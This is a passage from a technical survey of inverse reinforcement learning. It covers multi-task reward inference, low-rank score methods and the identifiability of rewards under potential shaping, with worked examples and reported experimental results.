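PEMIRL and Meta-InfoGAIL imitated the expert about equally well, and both policies failed when the barrier moved. Only PEMIRL's reward could train a successful new policy. Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator gives nearly the same output for every action by the end of training, so it contains almost no information about the goal. With two of the ant's legs disabled, a new policy scored 153 when trained on PEMIRL's reward, −39 on Meta-InfoGAIL's and 331 on the true reward.

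This is good evidence that a neural network can recover a reusable reward from one demonstration of a new task. But the tasks within each environment were very similar. The maze tasks differed only in the position of the goal, and the ant tasks differed only in whether the ant should walk forwards or backwards.

### Better imitation without a reusable reward

*SMILe* (Seyed Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel) uses an encoder network to summarize a task's demonstrations and feeds the summary to both the discriminator and the policy. The discriminator's training determines what the summary contains. After training, the policy can attempt a new task from a demonstration without further learning.

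The baseline was behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. HalfCheetah had to run at speeds between 0.05 and 2.95 that were not in the training tasks. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average and behavioural cloning by 0.93. Even with 64 demonstrations, behavioural cloning missed by 0.47. Its small errors lead to states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. SMILe learns by acting in the environment, so it can practise staying close to the states the expert visited.

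Another of their tasks resembles the two-flag mountain car. An ant receives two lists of numbers and must walk to one of two places, according to a hidden rule that it can infer only from demonstrations. SMILe chose correctly in 68% of episodes, while behavioural cloning was at chance. A third method, which could query an expert for the right action during training, reached only 67%, so most of the remaining errors probably come from inferring the rule. Adversarial training can evidently learn some behaviour with two modes, so Gleave and Habryka's explanation may be too broad.

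These experiments tested only policies. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that maximum entropy IRL is defined by matching how often the expert visits each state and takes each action, not by recovering the expert's reward. They suggest that "imitation learning" is a more accurate name for methods that recover only a policy, which would make SMILe's results evidence about imitation.

The same applies to *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023), which adds skills that several tasks can share. At each step, a high-level policy chooses a skill based partly on the previous one, and a low-level policy chooses an action for that skill. The demonstrations have no labels for tasks or skills, so the algorithm alternates between inferring the labels and training the policies on them, much like expectation-maximisation.

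In a simulated kitchen, each of 24 tasks was a sequence of four jobs, such as moving the kettle or operating a switch. The method scored 353, compared with 400 for the expert. Without the task variable, it scored 84, because it could learn only an average policy for all the tasks. Replacing AIRL with GAIL lowered the score to 212.

Chen and colleagues also reused skills in new mazes, where agents that started with the skills learned much faster than agents trained from scratch. The researchers supplied the reward for reaching the goal in those mazes, so the experiment did not test whether the learned reward can also be reused.

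### Can training on several tasks make a reward reusable?

In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) test reuse most directly. They assume that each task's reward combines a known part for the task itself with an unknown "common-sense" part that all the tasks share. For example, a programmer can easily check whether a household robot has mopped the floor, but listing everything the robot should be careful about while mopping is much harder. Each task has its own policy and discriminator, and the discriminators all use the same network for the shared reward.

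The experiments used a simulated robot arm with tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. In one version, the true common-sense reward favoured moving the gripper at a speed of 0.8. In the other, it favoured motor commands with a total size of 3. Both rewards are very simple and don't depend on the task.

Glazer and colleagues first learned the shared reward from a single task, with 60,000 expert trajectories. The policy trained alongside the reward learned the right speed, but a new agent trained with the finished reward did not, even on the same task. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was only 0.18. With so many trajectories, a shortage of demonstrations probably doesn't explain the failure.

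They then used five versions of one job, with the target in different places. New agents reached 82–93% of the desired speed when the same job had a new target, but only 20–50% on other jobs. In a separate experiment, an agent with no common-sense reward reached about 40%, so the learned reward was probably no better than none on other jobs.

Finally, they learned the shared reward from six different jobs with five targets each, and trained a new agent on a job that was not among them:

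| Agent | Speed (target 0.8) | Command size (target 3) |
|---|---|---|
| True shared reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Learned shared reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |

The learned reward closed about three-quarters of the gap in speed and 86% of the gap in command size, and the agents still completed the job at least 98.9% of the time. The correlation with the true reward for speed rose to 0.88.

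Task variety probably helps because it rules out rewards that fit the demonstrations by accident. If every expert closes the same drawer, a reward for following that path explains the demonstrations as well as a reward for moving at the right speed. Experts who do different tasks follow different paths but all move at the same speed. Fu and colleagues' state-only restriction would not have solved this problem, because speed depends on two successive states and command size depends on the action.

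The result relies on knowing each task's own reward, which multi-task IRL normally has to infer. Glazer and colleagues also tried learning the whole reward for each task with a multi-task version of AIRL. Even with demonstrations of the test task, the resulting agent completed it only about two-thirds of the time and moved at a speed of 0.11, slower than the agent with no common-sense reward.

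## Can the cost depend on shared structure instead of the number of tasks?

A thousand commuters may differ only in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding. If every task's reward function is a mixture of a few shared components, an algorithm could do the heavy computation once per component and then estimate only the proportions for each commuter.

However, mixing rewards doesn't mix the optimal Q-values in the same proportions. In the five-cell corridor, stepping right from cell 3 has a Q-value of 0.9 for the gold-seeker and 0.729 for the silver-seeker. For someone who values each metal at 0.5, averaging the two gives 0.81, but the correct value is 0.45 because the walk ends at the first metal. A method that mixes rewards therefore still has to plan for each mixture. Mixing descriptions of behaviour and computing the rewards from those works better.

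### Adding tasks one at a time

An early version of the idea mixes rewards. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that arrive in sequence, such as a household robot that learns to load the dishwasher and later to set the table. They write the feature weights of task $t$ as

$$\theta^{(t)} = L\, s^{(t)}$$

The columns of $L$ are $k$ shared reward vectors, and $s^{(t)}$ lists how much of each the task uses. When a task arrives, the algorithm takes four steps:

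1. Run single-task maximum entropy IRL on the new demonstrations to get weights $\alpha$.
2. Estimate the curvature $H$, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from $\alpha$ in each direction.
3. Choose $s$ to minimise $(\alpha - Ls)^\top H (\alpha - Ls) + \mu \lVert s \rVert_1$, where the last term favours using few of the shared vectors.
4. Adjust $L$ to suit all the tasks so far.

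The curvature determines which reward weights sharing affects. If the demonstrator never goes near lava, changing the lava weight hardly affects the fit, so the shared vectors can set that weight for the new task. Later tasks also alter the rewards of earlier ones, because they change $L$. The algorithm can repeat step 3 for an old task without running IRL again.

Mendez and colleagues tested this method on 100 tasks in a grid of coloured objects and on 100 simulated drivers with different preferred lanes and speeds. Once it had trained on enough tasks, it recovered rewards more accurately than single-task inference, and its reward estimates for earlier tasks generally improved as it trained on later ones. On the grid, some of the shared vectors each came to represent the area around objects of one or a few colours.

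Learning a grid task took 17.1 seconds with sharing, compared with 16.6 for single-task inference alone. Sharing therefore adds little time, and the time per task doesn't grow with the number of tasks. But 100 tasks take about 28 minutes either way, because single-task inference still runs for every task.

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) avoids the separate planning runs. For each demonstrator, it trains a network to predict how much of each shared feature she will go on to collect. Weighting these predictions by her preferences gives Q-values. The method needs no simulator to infer the rewards, but it learns separate predictions for each demonstrator, so that part of the computation still grows with the number of demonstrators.

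### Rewards from a linear equation

An algorithm can compute rewards from behaviour without planning, much as ValueWalk computes them from Q-values. For an expert who follows the soft Bellman equation, the logarithm of an action's probability is its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state. Rearranging gives

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

We can estimate $\pi$ from the demonstrations, but any choice of $V$ gives a reward that explains them equally well, so we need one more condition. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, use a normalisation. The researcher chooses weights $\mu(a \mid s)$ over the actions and assumes that the weighted average reward in each state is a known number $g(s)$. For example, we might know that doing nothing always has a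 reward of 0. Averaging the equation above then gives

$$V(s) = g(s) - \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s) + \gamma \sum_a \mu(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

This equation is linear in $V$ because we fixed $\mu$ in advance, so it has no maximum or logarithm of a sum over future actions. Solving it is like computing the return of a fixed policy, with no search for an optimal one.

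In the earlier two-state world, where the only reward is 1 for staying in B, a soft-optimal expert switches from A to B with probability 0.665 and stays in B with probability 0.844. Suppose we know that switching has a reward of 0. The equations are

$$V(A) = -\log 0.665 + 0.9\,V(B), \qquad V(B) = -\log 0.156 + 0.9\,V(A)$$

Their solution is about 10.94 for A and 11.70 for B. The reward for staying in B is then $\log 0.844 + 11.70 - 0.9 \times 11.70$, which is 1, and the same calculation for staying in A gives 0. We have recovered both rewards without trying any candidate rewards.

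In larger problems, van der Laan and colleagues train a classifier to predict the expert's actions, then solve the linear equation with a short series of regressions. Both are standard tools, and the method needs no model of the dynamics. It generalises DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns a key part of the solution only from steps where the expert took one particular reference action, while theirs uses every step. In a simulation with 40 actions, their method's mean squared error was below 0.5, compared with more than 4 for DeepPQR.

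The reward estimate is less reliable for rare actions, because estimating a probability as 0.1% when it is really 1% changes its logarithm by 2.3, and the bound on the reward error grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If we only want to compare two policies in the original environment, we can skip the linear equation and use $\log \pi$ as the reward, but we need the normalised reward if the environment changes.

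### One table of scores for all the tasks

Tran and colleagues extend this method to many tasks by estimating all the policies together. They give each action a score, which is the logarithm of its probability relative to that of a reference action $a_0$:

$$\Theta_i(s,a) = \log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0 \mid s)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\, \phi_j(s,a)$$

The scores form a table with one row per task and one column per state and action. The second equality is the low-rank assumption, which makes every row a mixture of the same $k$ rows $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$. With 128 tasks, 6,561 states and ten actions besides the reference, the full table has 8.4 million entries. With $k = 4$, the shared rows and the tasks' weights take about 263,000 numbers.

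The method then has three steps:

1. Fit the weights $W$ and the components $\phi$ to everyone's labelled demonstrations by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large values.
2. Turn each component into a reward by solving the linear equation.
3. Add up these $k$ rewards for each task, using the task's own weights.

Step 2 needs only $k$ solutions because the operation that turns log-probabilities into rewards is linear. If we call it $\mathcal{L}$ and set $g = 0$, then

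$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}\, \phi_j\Big) = \sum_j W_{ij}\, \mathcal{L}(\phi_j)$$

The right-hand side contains the same $\mathcal{L}(\phi_j)$ for every task, so the same four solutions work for 128 people or 128,000. Each extra person needs only her own weights. If $g$ isn't zero, a fifth solution accounts for it.

However, to turn the scores into log-probabilities, we have to subtract $c_i(s) = \log \sum_a \exp \Theta_i(s,a)$ so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This term is not a mixture of shared components, so the exact calculation can require solving for every task separately. Tran and colleagues leave the term out of their practical version.

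The omission can lead to wrong predictions. In the two-state world, with switching as the reference action, both scores for switching are 0, so the linear equation gives $V = 0$ everywhere. The rewards therefore equal the scores, −0.69 for staying in A and 1.69 for staying in B, when the correct values are 0 and 1. If B closed, so that both actions left the expert in A, she would choose each action half the time, but the shortcut predicts that she would still choose "switch" 67% of the time.

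Those rewards still have a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, which is how Tran and colleagues measure accuracy. They compared the two versions in twelve settings. The exact version did better in five, the shortcut did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. With five to eight tasks, the exact version took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as the shortcut, and the gap widens as tasks are added.

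In a small finite environment, the exact version need not be slow, because the equations for different tasks differ only in their constant terms. An algorithm could invert one matrix and reuse it for every task. The shortcut saves the most time when a neural network has to approximate each solution, as in these experiments.

### Similar rewards can produce less similar behaviour

*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies low-rank rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. Tran and colleagues instead assume that the scores are low-rank, which makes the linear shortcut possible and lets them check the assumption against observed choices.

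Low-rank rewards don't guarantee low-rank scores, because soft planning is nonlinear. Suppose another person in the two-state world values staying in B at 2 instead of 1. The two rewards are multiples of each other, so one component describes both. But the size of the score grows by a factor of 2.43 in state A and 2.18 in state B, so the two rows of scores aren't multiples of each other and need two components.

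The same thing seems to happen in larger environments. Tran and colleagues built their simulated rewards from four features. Accuracy stopped improving at $k = 4$ in one environment but kept improving beyond that in the other two. Choosing $k$ too low gradually worsened the results, and choosing it too high did little harm.

### Learning about states a person never visited

Sharing components also lets us infer what somebody would do in a state she has never visited. Suppose the reward functions of a town's residents share two components, and the town has a station where people choose between the train and the bus. We know from choices elsewhere that Ann's weights are (1, 0), Ben's are (0, 1) and Cara's are (0.5, 0.5). Cara has never been to the station.

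Ann takes the train 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 2, and Ben takes it 27% of the time, which corresponds to a score of −1. The first component therefore has the value 2 at the station, and the second has the value −1. Cara's score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so we predict she will take the train 62% of the time.

Now suppose that Ben has never been to the station either, but Dan, whose weights are (2, 0), has. Ann and Dan tell us only about the first component, so Cara's score could be anything, however many of their trips we record. The people who visit a state must together cover all the shared directions there, and each person must visit enough informative states to reveal her own weights.

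Tran and colleagues express this requirement with a coverage coefficient $c_0$. For each error that the estimator could plausibly make, they compare the part that shows up in recorded pairs of task and state with the size of the whole error. The coefficient is the smallest such ratio. It is zero if some error could hide entirely in pairs that nobody recorded. If it is positive, then for large $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error in the scores is at most a constant times

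$$\frac{1}{c_0} \sqrt{\frac{k\,\nu \log\left(2(N + |S||A|)/\delta\right)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded decisions, $N$ is the number of tasks, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\nu$ depends on how the recordings are spread out. The constant depends on $|A|$ and the largest allowed score.

In their example, with two tasks, two states and one component, one task never visits one of the states. They show that $c_0$ is at least 1/76, so the method recovers every score given enough data. With scores between −1 and 1 and 95% confidence, the theorem's bound doesn't exclude any possible estimate until there are hundreds of billions of decisions. We therefore need experiments to find out how much data recovery takes in practice. In simulations, the error fell with more data at the predicted rate.

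They also tested the coverage condition directly. At selected states, they deleted recordings from the tasks that contributed most to one shared direction. At other states, they deleted the same number without targeting that direction. The extra error appeared mainly in the targeted direction and grew as they deleted more. This is good evidence that the error depends on who visits a state as well as how often people visit it.

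### Results in three simulated environments

The experiments used three environments:

- **FourRooms:** an agent collects coloured objects in a 19 × 19 grid and sees only the area around it.
- **Highway:** drivers differ in how they weigh speed, collisions, distance to the car ahead and lane changes.
- **RecSim:** users click on recommended items and lose interest in a topic after five to eight clicks.

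The table gives results for 128 tasks with 500 recorded decisions each. The algorithms had no information about which features the rewards depended on. The correlations compare inferred and true rewards in states that appear in other tasks' data but not in the task's own. Separate inference applies van der Laan and colleagues' method to each task. The cluster method uses four groups and adapts Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' algorithm for unlabelled demonstrations.

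| Environment | Shared components | Separate inference | Four clusters | Speedup over separate inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 13× |
| FourRooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 6× |
| RecSim | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 4× |

The running time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$. Going from 8 tasks to 128 therefore multiplied it by about 1.8, while the running time of separate inference grew by a factor of about 16. This slow growth can't continue indefinitely, because the classifier has to process all the demonstrations, and their number is proportional to $N$.

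Sharing components had a larger advantage over separate inference when there was less data. With only 100 decisions per task on Highway, the shared components still scored 0.84, while separate inference scored −0.10, meaning its rewards pointed slightly in the wrong direction. Separate inference nearly caught up on Highway at 10,000 decisions per task, but more data didn't help it catch up in the other two environments. In RecSim, for example, a user who likes one topic rarely builds up clicks on the others, so longer recordings still lack states with many clicks on those other topics.

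The cluster method performed as well as the shared components on Highway but much worse elsewhere. It gives each task a weighted average of the cluster rewards, which always lies between them, whereas the weights on shared components can have any size or sign. In a test with five to eight tasks, the shared components outperformed the cluster method in every environment, even when it used the best number of clusters.

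Adding tasks made the shared method faster per task and more accurate on new tasks, but hardly changed its accuracy on the tasks used for training. Tran and colleagues learned the components from one group of tasks, then fitted only the weights for new tasks. Increasing the first group from 8 to 128 tasks raised the correlation on the new tasks by about 0.15.

To test predictions in a changed environment, the researchers made RecSim recommend fewer items on each user's favourite topic, which pushed users into unfamiliar states. Policies based on the shared components came closest to the best possible return. Each extra 10% of time in unfamiliar states lowered the return of separate inference and IQ-Learn by about 17 percentage points, but had no clear effect on the shared method. This test is stronger evidence than the correlations because it measured behaviour and used the shortcut. However,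 it covers only one environment, since plausible changes to the other two didn't push the agents far enough into unfamiliar states.

### Where the saving stops

The method needs $k$ solutions to infer the rewards, but predicting what everyone does next can still take $N$ planning runs. After a train line closes, each commuter chooses a new route, and a planner has to solve the soft Bellman equation for each commuter's reward in the new network. The planner can't combine solutions for different rewards to get the solution for a combined reward, for the same reason that it can't combine the Q-values in the corridor. Comparing a few fixed policies is easier because each policy's return is linear in the reward, so $k$ evaluations per policy are enough for all $N$ commuters.

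The proofs also cover only the exact calculation in a finite world with known dynamics, while the experiments use the shortcut, neural networks and, on Highway, continuous states. Nobody has yet bounded the error that the shortcut adds.

Every task must also satisfy the same known normalisation. If we assume that staying at home has a reward of 0 for every commuter, but some of them dislike it, our estimates of their other rewards will be wrong, and our predictions for a new transport network may be wrong too. Tran and colleagues normalised the true rewards in the same way before calculating the correlations, so we can't tell from those figures how much a wrong assumption would affect the results. All the experts were simulated, and the method has not been tested on real behaviour.

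Finally, the method produces a point estimate for each task and no posterior, so Cara's 62% comes with no measure of uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* offers confidence intervals for some related questions, such as how well an agent would do if it had to choose again from fewer actions. An interval for Cara would also have to allow for errors in the components she shares with everyone else. If we knew those components, uncertainty about her weights would be easy to carry over to her reward, which is linear in them. Uncertainty about the components is harder to handle because each alternative set needs another $k$ solutions.

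## Would unlimited demonstrations determine the rewards?

Unlimited demonstrations would not determine the rewards, even if we knew exactly how the experts choose their actions. They would still leave one number per state undetermined in each task's reward function. Recording the same person under different conditions helps more than recording more people with other rewards in the same environment, because each added reward function brings its own unknowns.

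All of this assumes that our model of the expert is correct. A wrong model causes further problems, which come later.

### One free number per state

A soft-optimal expert takes every action some of the time, so a long enough recording reveals her exact policy in every state she can reach. Her reward then follows from the rearranged soft Bellman equation in the previous section:

$$R(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

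where $v$ is her soft value function, which we can't observe. Cao and colleagues prove that any $v$ fits: each choice gives exactly one reward function that has those values and produces the observed policy.

To see why, pick any $v$, compute $R$ from the formula, and work out the soft value of a state under that reward:

$$\log \sum_a \exp\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big) = \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{v(s)} = v(s)$$

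The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. That equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the value function, and the corresponding policy is the one we observed.

If we subtract a function $\Phi$ from $v$, the reward changes by $\gamma$ times the expected $\Phi$ of the next state, minus $\Phi$ of the current state. This is potential shaping, with $\Phi$ as the potential. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational expert leaves the same ambiguity as a soft-optimal one. An expert who never makes mistakes leaves more ambiguity, because we can learn from her choices which action is best but not by how much.

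### Two rewards with the same behaviour

Take the earlier two-state world, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose one person has a reward of zero for everything. A second person's reward is the same except for shaping, with a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B:

| Move | 0.9 × potential of next state | Potential of current state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
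| Stay in B | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| Switch from B to A | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Moving to B and staying there forever earns the second person 9 and then −1 at every step, for a discounted total of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as staying in A. From B, staying forever is worth −10, and so is leaving at once and remaining in A. The two options are therefore equally good in each state, even though her rewards make her look as if she badly wants to get to B and would hate to leave.

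In general, the potentials cancel along any path except the one at the start, which she can't change. Both people therefore choose each action half the time in both states, and nobody could tell them apart by recording their behaviour in this world.

### More tasks bring more unknowns

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ unknowns. The policy gives us only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so we are $n$ numbers short. On a grid with 100 states and four actions, perfect data for one task give us 300 numbers for 400 unknowns, which is 100 too few. For twenty tasks, they give us 6,000 numbers for 8,000 unknowns, which is 2,000 too few.

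Of the 100 missing numbers per task, 99 can matter. The other is harmless because adding a constant to $v$ adds the same amount to every reward, which never affects a choice if the process goes on forever.

When demonstrations can't distinguish between rewards, a prior can do so only by assumption. Suppose each reward in the two-state world has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero reward then has a prior density about $3 \times 10^{39}$ times higher than the shaped one. Demonstrations don't change this ratio, because both rewards make them equally likely. Bajgar and colleagues give this kind of ambiguity as one of their two reasons for inferring a posterior instead of a point estimate. A posterior shows the ambiguity, but along these directions it reflects only the prior.

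Learning the prior from many tasks doesn't determine the rewards either. Adding the same potential-based shaping term to everyone's reward shifts the population's average reward but leaves everyone's behaviour unchanged, so demonstrations from a thousand people fit the shifted population as well as the original. The choice between the two therefore depends on the hyperprior.

Low-rank structure helps when a person's own demonstrations leave out some states. But Tran and colleagues assume that the policies have this structure, and unlimited data would reveal the policies anyway, so they still need a normalisation to get a unique reward. If we instead assumed that the rewards were mixtures of a few components, there would generally be one free number per state for each component. For a thousand commuters, using four components would generally reduce the free numbers per state from a thousand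 to four, but that still wouldn't determine anybody's reward.

### The same person under different conditions

Suppose we record one person at two different discounts. Her reward is the same in both cases, so the formula for $R$ must give the same result with the unknown values $v$ at the first discount as with the unknown values $w$ at the second. On the 100-state grid, this gives 400 equations for 200 unknowns.

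In the two-state world we can solve them by hand. Someone chooses each action half the time at a discount of 0.9, and also at 0.5. The log-policies are then equal and cancel. For staying in A, the equation is $0.1\,v(A) = 0.5\,w(A)$, so $v(A) = 5\,w(A)$, and the same holds for B. For switching from A it is

$$v(A) - 0.9\,v(B) = w(A) - 0.5\,w(B)$$

Substituting gives $4\,w(A) = 4\,w(B)$, so the two states have equal values. All four rewards are therefore equal, which rules out the shaped reward. Someone with that reward would behave differently at a discount of 0.5, switching from A to B 98% of the time.

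We can't usually order a person to be less patient, but a game that ends with probability 4/9 after each step has the same effect, turning a discount of 0.9 into 0.5. A fixed deadline can also help. With one step left and nothing afterwards, the person with the shaped reward would switch from A 99.99% of the time, while the person with no preferences would still switch half the time. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations with a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and we know what the final state is worth. In a deterministic world where the person can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, games of $d+1$ steps are long enough, so the two-state world needs only two steps.

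Changing the dynamics works in the same way as changing the discount. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can check. Two experts with the same reward determine it up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

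where $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. A rank of $2n-1$ means that the equations leave only the harmless constant undetermined. On a 100-state grid, it was enough to change how often steps went astray from 40% to 20%, or to change only the discount.

Some rewards fail this test however many environments we try. A commuter may hate rain, but she can't affect the weather, so we can't tell from her choice of route how much she dislikes rain itself. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if some part of the state evolves regardless of what the expert does. This is often harmless, because nobody's plans depend on rewards they can't influence. Rolland and colleagues also show that the data are good enough to plan in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would add no further information about the reward.

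One experiment tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. After four experts with different winds, further experts added no information about the reward. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

Assumptions about features can help determine the reward when demonstrations alone don't, as in a model of a firm's investment decisions. The model has 400 states, each combining a level of capital with a productivity shock that the firm can't control. Data from two levels of volatility gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, remaining capital and investment. This assumption determined the reward exactly, with no unknown constant, but the result depends on choosing the right features.

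Environments that differ only slightly help little with real data. In the two-state world, suppose the second discount is 0.89 instead of 0.5. Under the shaped reward, the agent would then switch from A 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no preferences. We would need about 1,600 visits to A for that difference to reach two standard errors. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

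For multi-task IRL, observing each commuter before and after a change to the train network is therefore better than observing twice as many commuters only before it. If the rewards are mixtures of $k$ components, observing $k$ people under both conditions should generally be enough, provided their mixtures differ enough to separate the components. Their tastes must also stay the same when the network changes.

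### Choosing what the expert faces

An experimenter who can design the environments needs few of them. In the corridor, for instance, we could move the gold. Suppose a gold-seeker who never makes mistakes stands next to the silver. She walks on when the gold is six steps away and worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 to her, but takes the silver when the gold is seven steps away and worth 0.53. The silver must then be worth between 0.53 and 0.59 times as much as the gold.

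Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this to any reward that depends only on the state. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the expert choose between the two in each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds, halving the range each time, until she is indifferent.

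Each environment tests many states at once. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, it takes seven environments to identify the best state, seven to identify the worst, and seven more to estimate the rewards of the others. This recovers the rewards to that accuracy, up to a scale factor and an added constant, which demonstrations from an expert who never errs cannot determine.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also studied mazes in which the learner could only move the walls. On a 10 × 10 grid where one state had a reward of 10 and five had a reward of 1, the rewards inferred from even the best single maze were off by more than 5 for some state. When the learner can use several mazes, they propose always choosing the one guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They prove that this comes close to the best possible plan with only a logarithmic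 factor more mazes.

One can also keep the environment fixed and change the incentives. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person brings the same unknown reward to every task, and that each task adds a known reward. For example, a driver cares about courtesy to pedestrians whether she is parking or commuting. Glazer and colleagues made the same assumption in their robot-arm experiments, where the shared reward could be reused only after training on varied tasks.

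In the five-cell corridor, we could offer the gold-seeker a known bonus for taking the silver in cell 2, where the gold is worth 0.81 to her. If she walks on at a bonus of 0.30 but takes the silver at 0.32, the silver alone is worth between 0.49 and 0.51 to her. A learner that can choose both the tasks and the environment can narrow down the rewards this way in every state at once. For rewards between −1 and 1, eight demonstrations are enough to estimate each state's reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

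If the learner can't choose the tasks, it may never find the reward. When the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration, make no more mistakes and learn nothing else. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of mistakes instead. Their algorithm keeps track of a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre. Each time the human corrects it, it cuts the region through the middle. For $d$ unknown weights and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the number of mistakes is at most

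$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

With five features and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 408. With a separate reward for each of 100 states, it is about 164,000. They also prove that the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to $d$ in the worst case.

In an intermediate case, the learner has only one environment but can choose the bonuses. It can then identify the reward up to a constant if the available policies differ enough in how much time they spend in each state. It again can't infer how the reward depends on the weather, because every policy spends the same amount of time in the rain.

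Another option is to ask people to compare short pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of this kind, including comparisons of single steps, distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. If asked to compare one step from A to B with one step of staying in A, the person with the shaped reward would almost always prefer the first, while the person with no preferences would choose at random. Each person has to judge the step without considering where it leads. Gleave and Toyer note that such questions take more mental effort from the human.

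### When the ambiguity matters

Not every application requires the exact reward. Skalse and colleagues suggest checking whether all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. These rewards all give the same optimal policy in the environment where we recorded a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal expert, so the ambiguity is harmless if we only want that policy.

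In a new environment it may not be. If we rewire the buttons in the two-state world so that "switch" keeps the person where she is and "stay" moves her, someone with no preferences still presses each button half the time. But if we had inferred the shaped reward and attached its numbers to the buttons, pressing "switch" in A would now give a reward of 9 every time, for a total of 90. We would predict that she remains in A and presses it practically forever.

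If we instead attach the numbers to the moves, so that going from A to B gives 9 whichever button she presses, the potentials cancel as before and the prediction is correct. Shaping defined on moves doesn't change the optimal behavior under any dynamics, as long as the discount stays the same. But the original recordings don't show whether the 9 belongs to the button or to the move.

Random outcomes raise a similar problem. Suppose a walker steps along the edge of a lava pool, slips in 10% of the time, and behaves as if the step were worth −0.1 on average. Her reward might be −1 for slipping and 0 for staying on the path, but a reward of +8 for slipping and −1 for staying on the path has the same average and fits the data equally well. If she later slips half the time, the average becomes −0.5 under the first reward and 3.5 under the second, so she would head towards the lava if she followed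 the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on the next state, the data don't constrain an action's average reward wherever the dynamics change. Writing the reward as $R(s,a)$ only hides the problem, because a planner would then reuse the old average of −0.1, which is wrong if the walker wants to avoid the lava.

This result is a worst case that allows absurd rewards, such as a high reward for falling into lava. A sensible prior or a reward based on well-chosen features rules many of them out. But even with unlimited data, any confidence in a prediction for a new environment comes partly from those assumptions.

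### A distance that ignores shaping

The free potentials also make it hard to compare people. Two commuters with identical preferences could end up with very different numbers if an algorithm happens to pick different potentials for them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the EPIC distance, which Mone and colleagues used to score learned rewards, to deal with this. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

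$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are random states and actions, drawn independently. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving the current state and adds the discounted average for leaving the next one. A potential changes these averages by exactly as much as it changes the reward, so the potential cancels. In the two-state example, the shaped rewards of 0, 9, −1 and −10 all become 0.

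The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over some chosen set of moves:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

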